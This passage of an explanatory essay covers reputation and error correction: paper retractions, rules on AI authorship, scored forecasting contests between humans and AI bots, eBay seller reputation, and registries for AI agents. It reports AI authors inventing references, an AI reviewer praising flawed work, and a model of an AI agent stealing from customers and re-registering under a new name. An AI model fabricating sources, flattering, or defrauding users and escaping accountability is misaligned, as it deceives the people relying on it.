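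Citations acknowledge retractions more often when the paper caused a scandal. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier counts, including one for Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal partly retracted it in 2004 and fully in 2010. Between 2005 and 2010, 38% of the citations acknowledged a retraction, and between 2011 and 2018 about 72% did. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, nearly half did. Publicity thus does much to inform researchers of a retraction, which is the purpose of the notice. But Memon and colleagues also associate publicity with authors leaving science, so a quiet retraction may be better for an honest author and worse for the people who relied on her work.

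Correction becomes harder still once other research builds on the claim. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023) describes a team that emailed researchers whose papers had relied on retracted studies. Just over half replied, and 80% of those were unsure what to do or did not plan to amend their papers. Some said their paper was too old, or they had no time to redo the analysis. Others said removing one study would not change the overall result, which may sometimes have been true. A year later, journals had retracted one of the papers and issued warnings about eight more, but had directly linked only four of those warnings to the paper concerned.

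Retracted papers are also cited outside science. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* gives a newer count in its title. Readers cannot rely on chatbots to identify retracted papers, either. In a study the same site covered, several chatbots gave unreliable answers when asked which references in a list had been retracted. The list mixed work by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with many retractions, with papers by other people called J. Boldt.

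### What a good rule would reward

Scientists largely agree that honest mistakes are a normal part of research, as *Costly Collaborations* (2014) notes. The difficulty is getting people to admit to them. Consider an author who discovers an error in her own paper and cares only about citations. According to Lu and colleagues, a retracted paper loses 2.88 citations a year on average. If someone else reports the problem, the author's earlier papers together lose another 2.36. Owning up therefore costs her 2.88 citations a year, while silence costs her 5.24 if somebody finds the error and nothing if nobody does. Silence is the better bet unless the chance of discovery is more than

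2.88 / 5.24 ≈ 55%.

Very few errors can be that likely to come out, so scientists who report their own must have other motives, such as conscience or fear that a co-author will speak first. This calculation also assumes that honesty brings no extra penalty. If readers marked down a scientist's earlier work just as severely when she admitted an error as when someone else exposed it, silence would do her no more harm than honesty even if discovery were certain, and a purely selfish scientist would have no reason to report anything.

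Removing every disadvantage of correcting errors would create a different problem. In the listener's calculation, a source that reports its own error is reassuring only because poor sources seldom do. If poor sources reported their errors as often as good ones, an error would lower the chance that the source was good to 20%, as in the first section, whether or not the source reported it. A laboratory could publish carelessly, get the attention and withdraw whatever failed, and its apology would be about as uninformative as Copilot's.

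A good rule would take away the value of a false claim no matter who reported the error. It would add no penalty for an honest error that the authors reported promptly, but a heavy one for an error they knew about and hid. Credit for a correction would depend on whether it came before anyone threatened to expose the error, whether it stated exactly which results no longer held, and whether the authors tried to reach the people who had used those results. Many retractions should still count against an author, however candid each one is. Scientists already seem to follow part of this rule, since retracted papers lose citations even when the authors reported the error themselves, and authors with several retractions lose more citations to their earlier work. They do worst at reaching the people who relied on the retracted paper.

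The first part of the rule works for any speaker, because readers can stop using a false claim whether or not its author minds. The rest makes sense only for authors who can know about an error, decide whether to report it, and keep the same name afterwards.

### Authors who cannot take responsibility

In February 2023, COPE ruled that journals cannot list AI tools as authors because such tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It also said that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The ICMJE has a similar rule because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Oklahoma State University Library's *Publisher policies* quotes COPE as holding human authors responsible for the whole paper, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, a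 survey of such rules, finds that several also treat an author as someone who can be punished.

The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025). He thinks COPE has answerability in mind, and he accepts that AI systems cannot be answerable for a paper, but he denies that authorship requires answerability. He has a point, since a statistician on a medical paper may be unable to explain how a colleague handled the blood samples, and journals sometimes list an author who died before publication.

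In those cases, though, another author can usually explain. COPE's rule is easier to defend as a requirement that every paper have somebody who can answer for it than as a requirement on each author. Its newer advice on retraction has a similar emphasis. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, journals should now retract papers when there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research", and should treat undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation. A paper can therefore be retracted because nobody credible vouches for it, even if no one has shown that its findings are false.

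Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the rule. It was the first venue to require AI authorship, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose developers submitted a paper to it. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who ran the conference, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that an AI system had to be the first author and do a substantial part of the work, and humans could be co-authors. Three AI models reviewed 253 complete submissions, human experts also read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

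The organisers' software searched the web for every reference in every submission. When it found no match, it posted a public notice of concern on the site that hosted the reviews. The organisers estimated that only 44% of the submissions had no invented references. The true figure may be a little higher, because an automated search will miss some genuine but obscure works.

A human first author who had invented a reference would have to explain it. At Agents4Science, the AI systems that produced the references were first authors but had no enforceable duties, and the explaining fell to their human co-authors. The co-authors filled in forms disclosing how much of the work AI had done, and some reported there that many references were invented or barely relevant. Bianchi and colleagues also concluded that human co-authors need to check carefully for this problem.

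The AI models' names would also be of little use to a reader trying to apply the kind of penalty that Lu and colleagues measured. OpenAI's GPT models appeared on 30 of the 48 accepted papers (62.5%), and about a quarter of the accepted papers credited more than one model. A reader who trusted all 30 less because one contained a false result would be marking down work that different people had planned, supervised and checked. The human names may be more useful, since papers in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of those accepted.

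The reviewers had nothing to lose either, but some still caught errors. One noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Others were far too generous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 2.30. On the papers that human experts also read, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless" when the human reviewer suspected that it reported only favourable results. Human scientists flatter each other too, but an editor can stop inviting a reviewer who praises everything. The organisers could likewise stop using Gemini, and selecting reviewers this way works as long as some human experts still read the papers.

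More recent work with AI systems has gone back to the conventional arrangement. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) used its own system to automate part of a study on training neural networks. The researchers then checked and edited the manuscript and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a main talk after outside review. The paper describes the system as a tool and states that the human authors remain responsible for the methods and claims, so anyone who finds an error knows whom to ask.

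## Forecasters with scored records, human and machine

Journals can take years to decide whether a paper is unreliable. A forecast with a date and a probability is easier to judge, because once the date has passed anyone can look up what happened and calculate a score. Most people who make predictions in public give neither. Readers can't score a columnist's claim that the government "could well fall", and few would keep a record of her predictions even if they could score them.

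### Eighty thousand probabilities

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who reviewed the research on justification with Jennifer Lerner, scored experts' forecasts for about two decades. Starting in the mid-1980s, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 of these probabilities and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

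On average, the experts did hardly any better than someone who assigned equal probability to each of the three possible futures, and simple formulas that extended recent trends beat them. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and distrusted all of them a little did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. The experts whom journalists called most often were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, as one would expect if producers pick guests for their certainty and audiences don't track their accuracy. Tetlock did not publish the scores by name, so none of the 284 experts lost viewers because of a bad score.

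He also asked experts who had been confident and wrong how they explained it. Many defended their original view. Some said they had been almost right. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point out that the coup of August 1991 might easily have succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about timing, and that Quebec, for instance, would still leave Canada one day. Others blamed a shock that they said nobody could have foreseen.

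Any of these excuses may be true, but experts whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. If close calls are common, about as many should help a forecaster as hurt her, and over a few hundred forecasts they should roughly cancel out. The excuse about timing is harder to deal with, because an expert can keep using it indefinitely unless she names a new date.

### Hedged claims and vague ones

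Collins and Hahn, in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, found no clear sign that phrases such as "I suspect" protect a speaker's reputation from honest mistakes. They were testing the linguist Elin McCready's 2015 proposal that such phrases protect speakers in this way, much like the disclaimers in advertisements.

In their first four experiments, Americans recruited online read about people with reliable-sounding jobs and rated how reliable each one seemed, from 0 to 10. They rated them again after each person made an unlikely claim, such as a clinical nurse specialist recommending Valium as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants read the bare claim, and others read it prefaced with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". The ratings fell by about the same amount in both groups. Participants had noticed the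 hedges, since they rated the strength of the hedged claims at about 5 out of 10 and that of the bare ones at about 8. Two further experiments, which also covered cases where participants learned the outcome, found no reliable benefit from hedging either.

Most of this evidence comes from five invented scenarios, and people may be less forgiving of a nurse who is unsure about cough medicine than of a columnist who is unsure about an election. Still, it suggests that hedging does not explain how commentators get away with bad predictions. Vagueness is a more likely explanation, because a vague speaker never makes a definite claim. A hedge only lowers the speaker's confidence in a definite claim, so listeners can still find out that it was false.

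In 1951 Sherman Kent's office of estimates at the CIA reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An analyst who writes "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whether or not the attack happens, much as the Italian politicians protected themselves from fact-checkers by making more claims that nobody could verify.

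### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to score weather forecasts stated as probabilities. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the penalty for each forecast is (*p* − *o*)², and the Brier score is the average penalty. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

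Suppose a forecaster says 90% about each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Her score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25.

Almost all of it comes from the three misses, and for all her confidence she has done no better than a coin. Had she said 70% each time, she would have scored

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21.

Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can expect to do best by stating what she really believes. To see that the Brier score is proper, let *q* be her true belief. If she reports *p*, she expects a penalty of

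*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and grows as *p* moves away from *q* in either direction. A rule that looks just as fair can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, someone who believed the probability was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

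The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), gives her a reason to do research. If she learns enough to move from an honest 70% to an honest 90%, her expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The score also gives the nurse credit for hedging, which Collins and Hahn's participants did not. Collins and Hahn suggest reading a hedge such as "I suspect" as a probability of roughly 60%. If the claim is false, the penalty is then 0.36, compared with 1 for a flat assertion.

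So honesty is the best policy only for someone who wants a low average score. A pundit who wants invitations, or a fund manager who wants clients to stay calm, may do better by giving a number other than their honest estimate. For everyone else, the score can show whom to listen to. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later ran large scored tournaments and found that some amateurs, whom they called superforecasters, did well year after year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

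### Experts who want to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that an expert who cares only about seeming accurate usually won't be honest. ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that carry no direct penalty.) In their model, an expert receives private information and reports on it. Her audience later sees what happened and judges her ability from the report and the outcome together. She has no other stake in what she says. Yet unless her information has a special, balanced structure, she would have a reason to misreport to an audience that took every report at face value.

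The listener from the first section, with her even odds on good sources (right 90% of the time) and poor ones (60%), can serve as the audience. The expert doesn't know which kind she is either. Everybody thinks that a certain minister has an 80% chance of surviving the year. The expert's private information, which is right 75% of the time on average, points to his leaving. Putting the two together, she believes that his chance of surviving is

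(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 57%.

The expert has to predict either that he survives or that he goes. If her prediction comes true, the listener will put the chance that she is good at 60%, and if it fails, at 20%. She can expect that rating to average about 43% if she predicts that he survives, against 37% if she predicts that he goes. So she predicts that he survives, and the listener never gets the news that would have cut the listener's own estimate of his survival from 80% to 57%. With these numbers, the expert has an incentive to be honest only when opinion beforehand lies between 25% and 75%. Outside that range she conceals her information, which is when it would surprise people most, and a listener who understands this learns nothing from her prediction.

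Ottaviani and Sørensen find in their main examples that experts who can make finer-grained reports still lean towards what the audience expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. But an expert who knows how able she is, and whose audience expects her to state her final view, exaggerates it, since abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

If the expert could say "57%" and her employer paid her by Brier score, she would have no reason to misreport. But if the employer uses the score only as evidence of her ability and promotes whoever seems most able, she may again feel some pressure to misreport.

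A good reputation may make experts even more timid. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, model an adviser, such as a surgeon, who recommends either a risky course or a safe one. Patients who trust their surgeon follow instructions more carefully. If an operation then fails, they can't blame their own lack of effort, so the failure is stronger evidence against a trusted surgeon than against an unknown one. As her reputation grows, she needs stronger evidence before recommending surgery, as long as failures reveal at least as much about her ability as successes do. She should therefore operate less often and succeed more often when she does.

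This is a theoretical result in a working paper, and it seems to conflict with two results described earlier. In the model of rating agencies by Mathis and colleagues, an opportunistic agency is laxest when its reputation is best. Tetlock's most sought-after experts were bolder than the rest. The first conflict arises because the agency trades its reputation for fees, while the surgeon mainly wants to keep hers. The second probably arises because Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that everyone sees each outcome and correctly revises their opinion of the adviser, which television viewers do not do.

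Saying nothing may be a forecaster's safest course. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, study an analyst who may be an expert or a quack and who chooses when to make a single prediction. Predicting lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known, because quacks gamble on predictions too, and late predictions lower it more. Silence slowly raises it. The model produces this pattern only when the rewards at the very top are disproportionately large, but some evidence fits it, since studies of company earnings forecasts have repeatedly found the earlier ones more informative. A tournament can discourage silence by giving points for being right early and staying right, which pundits' audiences rarely reward.

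Tournaments bring a different temptation if only first place counts. Suppose 100 forecasters all think an event is 70% likely and the best score wins a prize. If they all say 70%, each can expect a hundredth of the prize. If one says 100% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. The prize therefore rewards misreporting even though the Brier score is proper. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that winner-take-all rewards may push experts to differ from one another in this way, whereas merely caring about how one compares with rivals need not.

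### Programs in the tournament

Programs built on language models now enter the same forecasting contests as people. Each program has a publicly available record and, as far as anyone can show, nothing of its own to lose.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test on which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer distinguish several systems statistically from superforecasters. The best of them, from the firm Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before. (Since March 2026 the institute has reported a rescaled Brier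 score, on which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that 50% is as good as a coin and 100% is perfect. The rankings are the same.)

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with this year's programs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in this objection. But the institute itself concedes that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

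Good Judgment's other complaint matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a record. ForecastBench has shown entrants the current market price, and one older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the entrants with enough resolved market questions to test had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either. Copying a price is not dishonest, and a proper score rewards it if the price is the best estimate available. But a user who sees only the score may credit the program with the traders' judgement.

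ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by then, and with so many entrants it is essential to allow for luck. If 527 programs with no skill each had a 5% chance of passing a test for skill, about 26 would pass.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets programs against people on live questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants forecasting such things as the price of Brent crude. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning program and estimates that it took him under 150 hours. It beat programs from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that they forecast only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*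 (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, likens the AIs' recent tournament successes to "exhibition results".

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best programs, called bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season so far. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

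| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference between the teams is tiny compared with how much scores vary between questions, so it gives little reason to think either team was better. Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot. The evidence is consistent with the best humans and bots being roughly equal on short-range questions, which is a large change from a year earlier.

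Other kinds of question remain open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, singles out conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AIs had done significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody can check a forecast about a Democratic victory if the Democrats lose.

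### What the score does when nobody is afraid of it

The people who entered the Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, which gave them much less reason to bluff than a single first prize would. Bots could not win any of the money, but Metaculus (2026) tells developers to enter them to find out how strong they are. The score affects what people do with a bot, but it doesn't deter the bot from carelessness, since a bot presumably doesn't look harder for evidence because its ranking has slipped.

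The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and that one start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government. Users can choose which bots to rely on, and choosing well makes a large difference. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the Pros, while a team of the top ten was practically level with them. But a user who picks bots by their past scores should check them on fresh questions, because some of the top ten in any season were just lucky.

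Developers can correct a forecasting bot's mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, draws on a survey of people who built bots for a tournament in autumn 2025. About two thirds of the prize-winners had gone through their bots' logs or worst misses by hand. One developer found that a mix-up over units had lost the bot 80 points on a single question. Among the winners, 38% kept their bots' forecasts within set limits, and those who did so tended to score higher. One overconfident mistake, perhaps from an old news story or an invented fact, can wipe out a season's gains. A developer's limits can keep a bot from forecasting 99%, much as the memory of a bad miss might restrain a cautious human forecaster.

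Developers can also train a model directly on questions whose answers are known. Honest reporting minimises a forecaster's expected Brier score whether or not the forecaster feels pride or fear, so training a program to lower that score should push it towards honest probabilities. A bad scoring rule would also shape the program's reports, and developers who trained it to come first in a large field could expect it to learn to exaggerate its confidence.

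The developers still have something to lose. FutureSearch, the start-up whose program came fifth in the Cup, bets on a prediction market with a portfolio that began at $100,000 and gained 6% between June and September. Poor forecasts would have lost the company money. But a client who acts on one bad forecast bears that loss alone, even if the program's average score is excellent.

Selection and repair both work for these forecasters because events show whether their predictions were right. AI accounts that write corrections on X depend instead on ratings from other users. Preseen, another start-up, is trying to score news commentators' track records to determine which of them its program should take into account. A columnist whose predictions scored poorly could eventually lose influence over the program, even if her readers never checked them.

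### Same name, different model

People who choose a forecaster by its record assume that the same forecaster will make the next forecast. Human forecasters change too, but a program can change much faster. Cassi's developers refined how it gathers and combines information between January and July 2026. The developer of any such program can also replace the language model inside it with a newer one.

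A forecasting record does not stay valid if the developer keeps the old model either, because a language model's knowledge stops at some date and its forecasts get worse as that date recedes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Letting the model search for news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

How much of a good record survives an update depends on how often updates spoil things. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the current version of a program is good. She thinks that an update leaves its quality unchanged four times out of five, and that otherwise the new version is as likely to be good as poor. After one update, the chance that the program is good is

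0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

After three updates with no new scores, it is about 70%. The record is still evidence, but more about the developer, who chose and tested the new versions, than about the program giving the answers.

The user can improve on that "four times out of five" if somebody scores each version separately. The public leaderboards partly do this. ForecastBench lists one of Cassi's entries as "Cassi-2026-05-10", and Metaculus gives its own bots names such as "metac-gemini-2-5-pro+asknews", which identifies both the model and the news service it uses. These names let a reader see whether a developer's new versions usually perform as well as the old ones. If every version were listed as "Cassi", a bad month could be due to bad luck or a worse model, and the average would mix the scores of discontinued versions with those of the one on sale.

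Separate scores take time to build up, however. A new entry appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, though early results on the data questions arrive after about ten. Developers can try to shorten the wait by testing a new version on old questions with only the news available at the time, which no human forecaster could do. But the model's training data may include the answers, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work. Only questions that closed after its training data ended give a fair test, and there are few of those for a new model.

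Scores for forecasts about the distant future arrive too late to be useful. Someone who asks a program in 2026 about the world in 2031 cannot check its record on five-year questions, because AI forecasters this capable have not existed for five years. By 2031, the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model that made the forecast, and the score will go to a different model with the same name.

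## Online sellers and AI agents that can change their names

Online sellers can change their names and carry on as before, unlike a forecasting program, which can keep its name while its developer replaces everything behind it. A seller's description of goods is a public claim, which the buyer can check when the parcel arrives. Buyers also pay more to sellers they trust, so researchers can measure in dollars what a good record is worth and how much a seller loses by abandoning it.

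### One postcard dealer, eight names

On eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale. In the early 2000s, the site showed a single score beside each listing, the number of customers who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. A seller with a poor score could register again and start from zero.

Sellers with high scores often get better prices, but they may also take better photographs or answer questions faster. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) separated the effect of a seller's record from the effect of skill by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and over twelve weeks listed 200 pairs of closely matched lots of vintage postcards, choosing at random which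 lot in each pair to sell under his old name. He gave all buyers the same service, and he listed the two lots in each pair in different weeks and layouts so that nobody would notice the experiment.

In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the old name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots under the old name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to roughly 18%. Some of the premium may have come from people who had bought from Swanson before and didn't need a public score to trust him. They accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under the old name and 11% on lots under the new names.

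To test the effect of a bad record, the researchers then bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the two accounts in a pair differed in what buyers would pay, the one with complaints did better 11 times out of 20.

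Buyers had good reason to pay attention to such complaints. Among eBay sellers with five to 20 positive ratings, those with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, while those with one earlier blemish got one on 2.5%. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score, which barely changes after one complaint, and never clicked through to the comments. In 2003 eBay also began showing the percentage of positive ratings. Cabral and another economist, Ali Hortaçsu, found that negative feedback affected prices only after that change.

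### When it pays to cheat and start again

A premium of 8% may be enough to keep a seller honest, depending on what the seller could gain by cheating. Let *v* be what a seller earns in each period under an established name, and *w* what the seller would earn under a new one. Let *g* be the one-time gain from deceiving buyers, and *k* the cost of starting again under a new name, such as fees and the value of the time spent setting up an account. As before, δ is the value today of a unit of money due next period.

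An honest seller earns *v* in every period. A cheat earns *v* + *g* in this period, pays *k*, and earns *w* in every period after that. The cheat therefore gives up *v* − *w* in each later period, which is worth δ(*v* − *w*)/(1 − δ) today. Honesty pays when

*g* ≤ δ(*v* − *w*)/(1 − δ) + *k*.

Suppose *v* is 10, δ is 0.9 and *k* is 1.

| Earnings per period after cheating | Largest gain at which honesty still pays |
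|---|---|
| 0 (the cheat can never return) | 90 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 1.9 |

The established name earns 10 in every row, so a valuable reputation does not deter much cheating by itself. The deterrent is the difference between what the old name earns and what its replacement would earn.

The formula overstates the effect of reputation because it assumes that the new name never catches up with the old one and that buyers always discover the deceit. If the new name catches up after five periods, the limit of 19 in the second row falls to 8.4. If buyers also discover the deceit only half the time, the limit falls to 4.2. Swanson's new accounts did not catch up quickly, however. They collected up to 17 positive ratings during the experiment, with no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

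### Honest newcomers pay for it

Buyers can increase the advantage of an established name over a new one by distrusting every new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random, can change their identities, and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a record. This is unpleasant for newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement in their game can sustain significantly more cooperation, because a cheat can always come back as a newcomer.

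When distrust moves a market from the third row of the table to the second, buyers are safe even if sellers could gain ten times as much by cheating, but every honest newcomer earns 1.9 less per period. Swanson took a similar loss when he sold the same kind of postcards under new names, packed just as carefully, for about 8% less.

Mild suspicion of new names doesn't remove the incentive to change them, as the example of the listener from the first section shows. She trusted an unknown source's next claim at 75%, and cut that to 66% after one false claim. If she learns that a third of all new names belong to sources escaping such a record, her trust in a new name should be 72%. An honest newcomer then loses three points because of other sources' false claims, yet a discredited source still gains six by changing its name. To remove the incentive entirely, she would have to trust newcomers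 less than the evidence warrants.

Resnick and colleagues thought that eBay worked surprisingly well. One reason they suggested is that becoming a seller takes time and skill, which may put off people who could cheat more easily elsewhere. That protection is weaker if software can open the accounts and write the listings.

### An AI agent with more to lose and more to steal

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have begun to sell services and take payment for them. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its identity and return under another. The agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. In the paper's numerical examples, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent is the square root of the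 product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum.

In each period the agent either does the work for a fee or steals from its customers and restarts. In most of the numerical examples, the fee is 6% of the volume and an agent that steals keeps 70%. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both the fees the agent stands to lose and the money it could take.

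Whether reputation restrains the agent depends on which grows faster as its reputation improves, the value of its future fees or the gain from stealing. In the simplest case, ratings change very slowly. If δ is 0.95, a fee of 6% in every period is worth 6/0.05 = 120% of one period's volume, which is more than the 70% the agent would get by stealing, so its reason to stay honest grows with its reputation. If δ is 0.9, the fees are worth only 60%, and the temptation to steal grows instead. With the paper's re-entry cost (5% of the maximum volume) and the small income from a fresh start included, the agent then stays honest until it handles about 45% of the maximum volume. Above that it gains more by stealing, so it would rob the customers who chose the agent with the best and longest record.

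A permanent name can deter cheating less than a forced restart does. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart from almost nothing with one that keeps its name and only receives a bad rating. In their numerical results, stealing was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to restart, because one bad rating does little damage to a long record. If Swanson had robbed one buyer and kept his old name, his score of more than 2,000 would have fallen by a single point. In the honesty condition, *w* is whatever the cheat earns afterwards, under any name.

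The market can also require a deposit proportional to the volume, and a thief forfeits this deposit. For the agent with a δ of 0.9, a 10% deposit reduces the net gain from stealing from 70% of the volume to 60%. If tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period, the value of honest work falls only from 60% to 57%. After the cost of re-entry, stealing no longer pays at any volume.

But an honest agent bears the cost of tying up money in every period, whereas a thief forfeits the deposit once. If δ is 0.95 and the cost is 7.5% per period, each unit of deposit costs an agent that stays honest forever 0.075/0.05 = 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit a thief loses. For a busy agent, a larger deposit can then make stealing more attractive relative to staying honest. Gatta and colleagues show that this never turns an honest agent into a thief in the slow-moving case, as long as honest work stays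 profitable. But larger deposits also make extra business less profitable, so an honest agent puts less effort into the quality of its work. Gatta and colleagues therefore favour a deposit just large enough to deter theft, preferably one that earns interest.

The model is not based on data, and it assumes that customers are rather trusting. They keep handing more money to better-rated agents even when those agents have the most reason to disappear with it. Customers who understood the problem would limit what they entrusted to any one agent. But the model does not require the agent to care about losses. It applies if the agent's owner compares the two payoffs, or if training has produced software that behaves as if it compared them. A deposit might not deter software that ignored money, but it could still compensate the customers.

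### A public record that certifies little

The closest existing thing to this market already has a public register. In August 2025 four developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum, one such blockchain, in January 2026. The standard describes one registry that gives each agent an identity, another that stores ratings from its clients, and a third for independent checks of its work. The designers wanted agents from different organisations to be able to judge strangers before paying them, without a company like eBay in the middle.

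In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry up to 13 May 2026 in the identity and ratings registries on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and examined who wrote the ratings. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each blockchain had a valid registration file listing any service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
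|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average ratings per reviewer | 4.9 | 387.4 | 40.0 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without the flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags mark what computer scientists call Sybil behaviour, in which one operator poses as many independent people. They are inferred from patterns in the data, so some may be wrong. An account that has given hundreds of ratings could be an honest monitoring service that tests whether agents respond. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that over 98% of the ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can seldom check. eBay, by contrast, accepted ratings only from the buyer and seller in a completed auction.

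The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but only from accounts recorded as theirs. An owner can open another account and post a rating from it for a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

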